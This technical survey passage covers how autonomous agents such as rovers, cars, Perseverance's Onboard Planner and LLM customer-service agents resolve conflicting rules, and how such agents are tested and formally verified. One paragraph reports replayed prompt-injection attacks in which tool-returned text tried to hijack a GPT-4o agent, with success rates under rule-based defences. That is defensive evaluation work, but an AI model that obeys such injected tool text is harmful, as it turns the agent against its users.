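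If the rover's task is to deliver a sample, this method makes it send, because a plan that fails the task is not a candidate. If delivery is only a rule, with the same rank and weight as the battery rule, and every step counts as one, sending and not sending tie, because deleting the transmission step repairs the battery rule and deleting the sampling step repairs the delivery rule. But this rover can't recharge, so it stays below the battery floor after sending. If the trace includes ten more steps of waiting, sending counts as eleven bad steps and not sending still counts as one. The result then depends on when the designers consider the mission over.

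Reyes Castro and colleagues tested their planner on a simulated car. The highest class banned driving on the sidewalk, and the second banned crossing a solid centre line. The third covered driving in the wrong direction and crossing a dotted line. The planner kept improving its answer as it ran:

| Scenario | Plan | Sidewalk | Solid line | Wrong direction and dotted line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule about solid lines | after 60 seconds | 0 | 0 | 28.3 |
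| No rule about solid lines | after 120 seconds | 0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| All rules | early | 0 | 2 | 48.1 |
| All rules | later | 0 | 1 | 25.17 |

The time available for planning can determine which rules an agent breaks, and by how much. A parked rover can usually wait for a better plan, but a moving car often has to act before it finds one.

Adding up violations within a class also lets a planner accept more of one kind of violation to reduce another. In another scenario, the car had to pass two obstacles in its lane. Returning to its lane between them scored 87.4, and staying in the oncoming lane scored 84.1, so the planner preferred to stay. Staying avoided two lane crossings, which Reyes Castro and colleagues had weighted at 10 points each to discourage frequent lane changes, but added about 17 points for the extra driving against the traffic.

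### Putting a price on each violation

With PDDL3's soft constraints, the rover's designers could keep the arm and sand rules hard and set penalties for breaking the other two:

```
(preference floor (always (>= (battery) 30)))
(preference deliver (sometime-after (unsent) (not (unsent))))
(:metric minimize (+ (* 3 (is-violated floor))
                     (* 5 (is-violated deliver))))
```

With these prices the rover sends, because a penalty of 3 is lower than a penalty of 5.

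The danger is that a planner may also pay the penalty when nothing has gone wrong. Suppose scientists ask for four samples, and each one that doesn't reach Earth also costs 5. If every drive uses the normal 15 units, the planner compares these plans:

| Samples delivered | Final charge | Penalty for the floor | Penalty for missing samples | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | 25 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
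| 3 | 15 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The best plan by this measure delivers all four samples and nearly empties the battery. The penalty was meant for emergencies, but the planner accepts it in exchange for more samples. The penalty also applies only once, because the floor counts as either kept or broken. After the first breach, saving the remaining charge no longer improves the plan's score.

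If each formula is simply true or false, suitable weights can prevent a planner from breaking an important rule to satisfy several lesser ones. In *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013) give each LTL formula a reward and look for the trace with the highest total. If n formulas are ranked from most to least important, a reward of 2ⁿ⁻ⁱ for the i-th one enforces strict priority, because each reward is larger than all the lower ones combined. The rover's four rules would have rewards of 8, 4, 2 and 1. With equal rewards, the rover's two options would tie, because each satisfies three rules.

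Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that when violations are measured in real numbers, no weights reproduce a strict order in general, and that weights depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misinterpret. The common alternative solves one optimisation problem per rule, starting with the most important, and takes longer the more rules there are. Halder and colleagues instead round each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combine the levels into a single number, with the most important rule's digits first. If the battery rule and the sending rule have eight levels each and the battery ranks higher, the number is 8 × battery level + sending level. One level of battery violation then scores 8 and one unsent sample scores 1, so the rover stops without sending. Rounding can also make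 negligible breaches count as zero, so that a shortfall of 0.1 units no longer stops the rover from sending a sample.

### Measuring how far a rule is broken

STL robustness can measure how severe a violation is, because it becomes more negative the further a run is from satisfying a formula. Wu and Lyu (2026), in *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, divide the formulas into non-negotiable and negotiable ones. Each negotiable formula gets an allowance δ ≥ 0, and its robustness must be at least −δ. Their method then finds the plan with the smallest total allowance. If the total is zero, the plan satisfies every formula, so the method relaxes negotiable formulas only when no plan can satisfy them all.

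The rover needs an allowance of 5 battery units to send. If the designers count unsent samples, it needs an allowance of 1 to stop, so it stops. If they count unsent megabytes and the sample produced 40, it needs an allowance of 40 to stop, so it sends. The choice of unit alone changes what the rover does, so the designers first have to decide how many battery units a sample is worth.

Several plans can also share the smallest total violation but distribute it differently. Wu and Lyu compare such plans by their consequences, such as the risk to each nearby road user, which they calculate by multiplying the probability of a collision by its severity and the road user's vulnerability. They discard a plan if another is better on at least one consequence and no worse on the others. Usually several plans remain, each better on some consequences and worse on others. Wu and Lyu prefer this method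 to a fixed priority order, which can't adapt to the context, but an agent with nobody to ask still needs a rule for choosing among the remaining plans.

Standard robustness can also hide many small breaches, because it depends only on the worst moment. For example, a different rover with solar panels that drops to 29 units on fifty nights has a robustness of −1, while a single drop to 25 scores −5. Büyükkoçak (2024), in *Advancing Optimization-Based Planning and Control of Mobile Robots under Temporal Logic Specifications*, gives a similar example with a signal that must stay above a threshold for 46 time steps. One run misses the last 9 steps and another misses 9 at each end, yet both get the same robustness, whether it is measured in distance or time. Büyükkoçak's measure is the fraction of the interval that would have to be cut, which is 9/46 for the first run and 18/46 for the second.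 It can also extend missed deadlines, and it removes a task completely once the change exceeds a set tolerance.

One measure of partial satisfaction averages the scores of two tasks joined by ∧. With three or more tasks, the result depends on how they are grouped. In (A ∧ B) ∧ C, task C counts for half and A and B for a quarter each, even though regrouping the tasks doesn't change the logical meaning. Designers who use this measure should check that the grouping reflects the importance they intend for each task.

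Another option is to multiply the size of a breach by its duration, as Censi and colleagues do in one version of a speed limit. This makes repeated small breaches count, but it can give a long, minor breach the same score as a short, severe one. If the minimum is 30 units, an hour at 29 scores the same as two minutes at zero. Only the second could end the mission, so a hard lower threshold is still necessary.

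### Giving up goals first

Many designers would rather have an agent abandon a goal than break a constraint. The agent drops its least important goal and plans again, repeating this until it finds a plan that satisfies every constraint. In the four-sample example, it would give up three samples and finish with 35 units, as the designers presumably wanted.

Once the rover is at R with an unsent sample, giving up the goal of delivering a sample no longer helps, because the sending rule still requires it to send the one it has taken. If a rule requires the agent to finish whatever it starts, an optional goal becomes mandatory once the agent starts on it, so the agent has to drop the goal before then. The shield's requirement of 70 units at C was meant to ensure this, but the 25-unit drive made that threshold too low.

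The published methods also disagree on whether goals should yield first. Reyes Castro and colleagues let the rules yield to the task, while the example hierarchy by Censi and colleagues places human safety at the top and progress towards the destination near the bottom. These choices fit different situations. A car may have to cross a line on the road to get past a broken-down vehicle, but it shouldn't endanger a pedestrian to arrive on time. Designers should therefore decide for each rule whether it can yield to the goal.

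### Waiting in a safe state

The rover can also postpone the decision by stowing its arm and waiting at R for instructions. While it waits, the battery rule holds and the sending rule is only "currently false". Waiting keeps both options open, whereas the rover can't take back a transmission.

But the rover uses power while it waits. If a heater switches on in the cold and uses 10 units, the rover drops to 25, which breaks the battery rule before the sample is sent. Sending it would then leave only 15. The designers should set a deadline for waiting, such as the last moment before the heater is likely to switch on, after which the rover follows the priority order. Without a deadline, the rover could wait until the mission ends and lose the sample.

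Stopping can be dangerous for others too. Wu and Lyu describe a self-driving car that must let an ambulance pass, never cross the centre line and keep its distance from obstacles. In a narrow lane it may be unable to do all three, in which case its controller finds no solution and the car stops in the ambulance's way. They cite reports of robotaxis blocking ambulances in San Francisco and Austin. A software agent that stops halfway through a transfer between two accounts may likewise leave the money in neither. A state is safe to wait in only if the agent can stay there for long enough without breaking important rules, according to a mission model that includes events outside its control.

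### Who decides the order

Engineers can calculate what each option would sacrifice, but that doesn't authorize them to decide whether a sample is worth 5 units of reserve. Censi and colleagues argue that national and global regulations should set priorities involving safety and liability, after an informed public debate. Manufacturers could then set the less important priorities. The rulebook supports this division because ranking two unranked rules, or adding a new rule at the bottom, never reverses an existing strict preference. Adding a rule higher up can reverse one, so anyone who uploads such a rule during a mission should first recheck the earlier decisions.

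The work increases with the number of rules. In 2019, nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in about a dozen priority groups.

People may find it easier to judge outcomes than to rank abstract rules. The rover's designers could ask the mission's scientists and engineers whether they would prefer a sent sample with 25 units of charge or an unsent sample with 35, and then repeat the question with less charge. The charge at which the answer changes is the lower threshold.

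### What the agent should record

When contact returns, people need to be able to tell a deliberate breach from a malfunction. Before it acts, the rover should record:

- its battery reading, and the fact that the last drive used 25 units when the model allowed at most 20
- the rules that it could not keep together
- the options it considered, and how far each would break a rule
- the version of the priority order that it applied, and the option it chose

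Afterwards it should add the charge that remained. The rejected options let people judge both the order and how the rover applied it.

Choi and colleagues built a filter that splits an STL mission into parts, tests whether a drone can satisfy each one, and uses a language model to explain the impossible parts to the operator. They acknowledge that two parts may pass separately even though no controller can satisfy both. The filter would miss the rover's conflict for this reason, since the rover can keep either rule alone. The software should instead search for a minimal set of conflicting rules, using the current charge and the energy needed to send. A language model can put the result into words but should not replace the search. When Choi and colleagues asked three older models directly about an impossible mission, ChatGPT-4o answered that it was feasible and the other two gave no clear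 answer.

If the rover sends its data, it can include the record in the same transmission. If it keeps the data on board, the record stays there too, unless the designers have provided a separate short status message. A message that used 2 units would leave the rover with 33, which is above the floor, and people on Earth could make the choice if they were able to reply before the deadline.

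## Judging whether an agent is fit to run without supervision

Before contact ends, someone has to decide whether an agent's planner, mission model, monitor and safeguards are good enough for it to run alone. The best documented decision of this kind concerns the Onboard Planner, which has scheduled the activities of NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars since 5 October 2023. Its developers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) relied mainly on tests, limits to what the planner can do, and a gradual introduction, and made little use of formal proof.

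### What the planner decides

For more than two years after Perseverance landed, people on Earth fixed the start time of every activity in advance. *Onboard Planning for the Mars 2020 Perseverance Rover* (Gaines, Chien et al., 2022) explains that the rover teams allowed generous durations, so that an overrun would cancel a later activity in fewer than one plan in 100. This left the rover idle when activities finished early. On the older rover Curiosity, activities took on average 28 percent less time than predicted. A rover stays awake while it waits for its next start time, and Perseverance uses more energy awake than its power source supplies.

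The Onboard Planner has less freedom than the small rover in the earlier examples. People still choose the activities and write the commands that carry them out. The planner decides when each activity runs, when the rover sleeps and when it heats its motors and instruments.

Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien (2020), in *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission*, define the constraints as fields attached to each activity, plus a few limits on the whole plan. They use no temporal logic, but the main constraints are easy to translate:

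| Constraint | What people specify | Equivalent formula |
|---|---|---|
| Start window | the earliest and latest start of an image | G (start_image → in_window) |
| Dependency | the image needs a successful drive first | G (start_image → O drive_succeeded) |
| Resource claim | activities a and b both need the arm | G ¬(running_a ∧ running_b) |
| Battery limit | a minimum charge | G (charge ≥ minimum) |
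| Peak power | a maximum total power | G (power ≤ maximum) |

All five formulas are safety properties, and a rover that did nothing would satisfy them if its charge stayed high enough. None of them requires the rover to take the image, so the planner can leave out an activity without breaking a constraint, even though the people who requested it consider it mandatory.

The dependency conditions can also lead a reviewer who assumes the usual meaning of "not" to predict the wrong behaviour. *In OBP We Trust*, by Parjan and Gaines, lists a requirement that the software treat a condition as false, even if it is negated, when it refers to an activity missing from the current plan and the last two plans. So "X has not been scheduled" is false when X is in none of those plans. This is the cautious choice, because a mistyped reference then holds an activity back instead of releasing it.

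These fields cover only some of the mission's rules. According to Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *Mission Systems Engineering*, Perseverance had about 800 flight rules when it landed, and software checked about 60 of them automatically.

### Why it never backtracks

The planner builds a schedule in one pass:

1. It takes the activity with the highest priority that it has not yet considered.
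2. For each constraint, it computes the start times that would satisfy it, and keeps the times that satisfy all of them.
3. Among these, it looks for a time when the battery can also supply the necessary heating and keep the computer awake.
4. If it finds one, it places the activity there. Otherwise it leaves the activity out.
5. It moves on to the next activity and never changes an earlier placement during that pass.

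This method is greedy, so it can miss valid schedules. Suppose activities a and b each need the arm for an hour. Activity a may start at 10:00 or 11:00, but b must start at 10:00. If a has the higher priority, the planner places it at 10:00 and leaves b out. A planner that could backtrack would move a to 11:00 and fit both.

JPL accepted this because the rover's processor runs at 133 MHz and handles about 90 software tasks. Agrawal and colleagues conservatively estimated that one pass would take 60 seconds and expected backtracking to take much longer. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) reports that a pass took six seconds on average in the first year of use. Between passes, a separate program runs about once a second. It starts an activity early if the rover is idle and delays one that isn't ready. The planner makes a new schedule after larger deviations, such as a failed activity.

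When the planner leaves out an activity, people need to know why. Agrawal and colleagues built a tool, Crosscheck, that reruns the scheduler with fewer activities to find the earliest point at which the missing one no longer fits. It then searches for the smallest sets of constraints that no start time can satisfy together, much as a solver finds a minimal unsatisfiable core.

Experienced operators still found some schedules surprisingly poor. Hazelrig and colleagues say the team taught these operators to expect nine out of ten activities to start as early as permitted, even when a later start would save energy. A rule of thumb like this helps people notice when the software behaves abnormally.

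### Limits on what it can do

Even a badly wrong schedule has to pass through other software before the rover acts on it. Gaines describes these software layers, which sit beneath the planner and also guard against mistakes in commands from Earth. The layers check activities for conflicts and monitor power, temperature and battery charge. The planner cannot change the times reserved for radio contact. Its sleep requests go to the same program that handles sleep commands from the ground, and that program checks that the rover will be awake for its next contact.

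These layers enforce the mission constraints and reduce how much a reviewer has to trust the planner's own code, which is about 45,000 lines long.

### How JPL tested it

Parjan and Gaines report that the tests for the first release covered 154 requirements and were organized into 32 groups, called verification activities. The team kept a table linking each requirement to the groups that provided evidence for it, and often tested one requirement in several groups. Reich and Chien (2025), in *Trusted Autonomy on Mars*, later counted 35 groups, 182 test cases and 139 requirements and guidance items passed. The two counts evidently cover different sets, so a reviewer should ask for the table as well as the totals.

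The team used four test setups, which trade speed for realism:

| Setup | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Plansim | the Onboard Planner | everything else |
| Workstation test set | all the flight software | computer, battery, heating, mechanisms, instruments |
| Mission system testbed | flight software and flight computer | battery, heating, mechanisms, instruments |
| Vehicle system testbed | a nearly identical rover on Earth | nothing |

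Most of the official tests ran on the workstation test set, at several times real speed.

In one test, activity C required A to succeed and B to finish. D could run only if C had finished or had not been scheduled, and E depended on D in the same way. An engineer made A fail while the plan was running. The planner correctly dropped C and still ran D and E. The driving team planned to use this pattern so that one failure would not cancel the rest of the day's activities.

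The team also took plans that Perseverance had already carried out, converted them to the new format, and ran them with the planner in control. Reich and Chien say these plans replaced a formal campaign of randomised simulations, which would have been critical if the planner had been in charge from landing. A new mission has no such history, so its team can't use this reason to skip the simulations.

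Testing uncovered 57 anomalies, which the team resolved by changing the software or adding a rule for operators. Several of the critical ones involved heating. A motor needs more heating on a cold morning than in the afternoon, so the energy an activity uses depends on when the planner schedules it. Neighbouring activities can share heating, and control of the heaters passes to another device when the rover sleeps. The planner must also handle heating that is still in progress when the schedule changes.

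After the tests on Earth, the team tried the planner on Mars three times between May and July 2023, using only its basic functions. They held a final rehearsal on the Earth-based rover in August. More than 150 staff had completed training before regular use began in October.

### Results on Mars

*Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the planner had carried out 384 plans covering 656 sols by 25 September 2025. Operators had returned to the old method only when the Sun came between Earth and Mars. According to Chien's 2026 talk of the same name, the totals had passed 400 plans and 700 sols by December 2025, with an average of 16 schedule revisions a day. Reich and Chien give a range of 5 to 55 revisions a day.

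Gaines lists five incidents in the first year that involved flaws in the planner's software. Two of them each caused the mission to lose an activity. In one, the planner failed to schedule the activity, partly for reasons unrelated to the software flaw. In the other, an unusual way of activating a plan exposed a flaw that made the software reject the whole file. In both cases the rover did too little, which is less dangerous than doing too much.

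The productivity gain seems real but modest. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports a paper's finding that the planner raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 percent. *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* (Chien, Francis and Gaines, Eos, 2026) says that idle time has fallen significantly. An informal analysis in Chien's 2025 talk found that optional activities, which run only if resources allow, added about 7.7 percent to the planned ones. All such figures depend on an estimate of what the rover would have done under the old method, because the same Martian days can't be run twice.

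### What formal methods contributed

Parjan and Gaines mention that the developers used model checking and static analysis, which JPL had also used for Curiosity's software. Reich and Chien list two kinds of tool under formal methods: a static analyser, which searches code for likely faults without running it, and tools that detect memory errors during tests. These tools can find a crash, but not a schedule that wrongly starts an image before the drive.

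The developers came closest to a proof with their argument that the scheduler always finishes because the input to each part of the algorithm is bounded. To make this argument work, they replaced a root-finding routine for heating with a table lookup. Neither account describes a proof that every schedule satisfies its constraints. The algorithm seems well suited to such a proof because it places an activity only after checking each constraint, but the proof would also have to cover the heating logic, where the critical anomalies occurred.

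### A reviewer's checklist

An assurance argument, also known as a safety case, states a claim about a system and links each part of the claim to evidence. Four questions test such an argument. The table answers them for the small rover with its shield, and for Perseverance:

| Question | Small rover with a shield | Perseverance's planner |
|---|---|---|
| What did someone prove? | The rover never breaks the arm, sand or battery rule, and can always still send its data | Each scheduling pass ends |
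| About which model? | A finite model in which a drive uses 15 or 20 units | The scheduling algorithm |
| Under which assumptions? | No drive uses more than 20 units, and the sensors are right | The inputs stay within their bounds |
| What covers the rest? | A monitor for drive costs, and a priority order for conflicts | Tests, lower-level checks, fault monitors and a gradual introduction |

Perseverance has the stronger overall case for running without supervision, although the small rover has the stronger proof. JPL's evidence includes hundreds of sols on Mars, while nobody has compared the small rover's model with a real vehicle.

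Even a long record without failures gives limited evidence about rare ones. Suppose each sol has the same independent chance of a fault serious enough to make operators abandon the planner. After 656 sols without one, they can be 95 percent confident only that the chance is below about 0.46 percent, or one in 220 sols. To be equally confident that it is below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 sols without such a fault, or more than 80 years. For rare and severe failures, a reviewer therefore needs an argument about how the system works as well as a count of successes.

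Some standards call for evidence of this kind. DO-333, a supplement to the airborne software standard DO-178C, lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis. They must justify the method, state their assumptions, and still test the software on its target computer. UL 4600, for vehicles that drive or fly without human supervision, requires a safety case but does not prescribe formal proofs. ASTM F3269 covers aircraft in which a monitor switches control from a complex function to a trusted backup. All three concern vehicles, so reviewers of software agents can use similar methods but cannot claim compliance.

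### Why outcome scores mislead

Developers often judge LLM agents by whether they complete their tasks. In the benchmark τ²-bench, a customer-service run passes if the company's database ends up in the right state. Xiao and colleagues used ContrAgent to replay 4,464 recorded runs by four models from 2025 and check them against 37 rules from the companies' written policies.

Claude 3.7 completed between 25 and 60 percent of tasks on all four attempts, depending on the type of business. When Xiao and colleagues also required all four attempts to follow the rules, the figure fell to zero for every type. Like the safe success rate in *The Verifier Tax*, this stricter measure reflects violations that the outcome score does not show.

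Much of this result comes from a rule in all three policies that forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 broke this rule in 97 to 99 percent of the runs that passed. Doing so is much less serious than paying a refund without permission. The zero shows that the agent did not reliably follow its procedure, but not how often it would have harmed a customer. A reviewer should therefore ask for the violations of each rule, with the serious ones listed separately.

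A clean score isn't conclusive either, because the 37 rules cover only what a program can decide from tool names, inputs and the order of calls. Xiao and colleagues left out rules that depend on facts in the company's database, so a run could break one of those and still count as compliant. On R-Judge, a collection of 571 agent records that people have labelled safe or unsafe, ContrAgent found 87 percent of the unsafe records, and 97 percent of its alarms were correct. The records it missed were unsafe because of what the text meant, not because of a forbidden sequence of calls.

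Reviewers should also check where the rules came from. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on GPT-4o that used text from a tool to try to take over the agent. Without a defence, 47.7 percent of the attacks succeeded, compared with 11.1 percent under contracts written without knowledge of the attacks and 0.79 percent under contracts learned from them. They rightly call the last result a diagnostic, because new attacks could look different. Even the 11.1 percent result relied on the benchmark's own list of legitimate targets for each task, which a real deployment may not have. Replay also can't show what an agent would do after a block, since the rest of the recording no longer applies.

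### Proving the code itself

The planner, monitor and enforcer are programs, and a fault in any of them can let the agent violate a correct specification. A reviewer should ask whether a proof about them covers the algorithm, the source code or the program that actually runs. Kosaian and colleagues verified a monitoring algorithm, while the developers of NASA's drone monitors verified C code.

Until recently, such proofs were too much work for most teams. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines, took 20 person-years. At that rate, verifying the 45,000 lines of Perseverance's planner would have taken about 90 person-years, so it made more sense to verify only a small monitor or enforcer.

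AI has now made formal verification considerably easier. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Because a separate program checks each proof, nobody has to trust the model that wrote it. People still have to read what each proof establishes and decide whether it is what they need.

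These statements can be narrow. For a library used with RISC-V chips, the proofs show that single-threaded test programs built from it cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A proof like this would not have ruled out the deadlock in the Remote Agent, which arose between two concurrent tasks. It also can't show that a monitor has the right formula. Proofs that took less work would help most with updates, because a team could repeat them whenever the code changed.

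### The "guaranteed safe AI" proposal

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose this kind of assurance for AI systems in general, including very capable ones. Their approach has three components:

- a world model, which describes how the AI system's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which defines the effects that are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

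The small rover's shield has the same structure, with the mission model as the world model. The guarantee can also be a limit on probability. The difference is scale. A general AI system might affect people's health, markets or politics, so its world model would have to include them.

Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) argues that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world, and that the most serious threats from AI involve systems too complex to model and measure precisely enough. For example, a proof that a molecule is harmless would need a reliable model of the human body. Even the small rover's simple model, which assumed that a drive uses at most 20 units, failed when one used 25.

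Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact if its errors are on the cautious side. This works when people know a reliable upper limit, but too much caution can leave no workable strategy. Once the designers allowed for every drive using 20 units, no strategy could guarantee the rover's mission. Supporters can also suggest starting with narrow tasks that already have good models, such as controlling a machine or writing software. That is probably the strongest reply, although it gives up the claim to cover AI systems in general. A system can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and switch to a simple backup when they differ. This helps only if the system detects the difference before harm occurs, and if the backup is safe in a situation the model did not predict.

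By late 2026, the verifier had advanced much further than the other two components. Language models can write proofs about ordinary software at a scale that was impractical in 2024, but they still mistranslate some rules into formulas, and there has been no comparable advance in building trustworthy models of open-ended environments. Systems such as ContrAgent avoid the need for such models by checking only tool calls, so their guarantees don't cover the effects of those calls.
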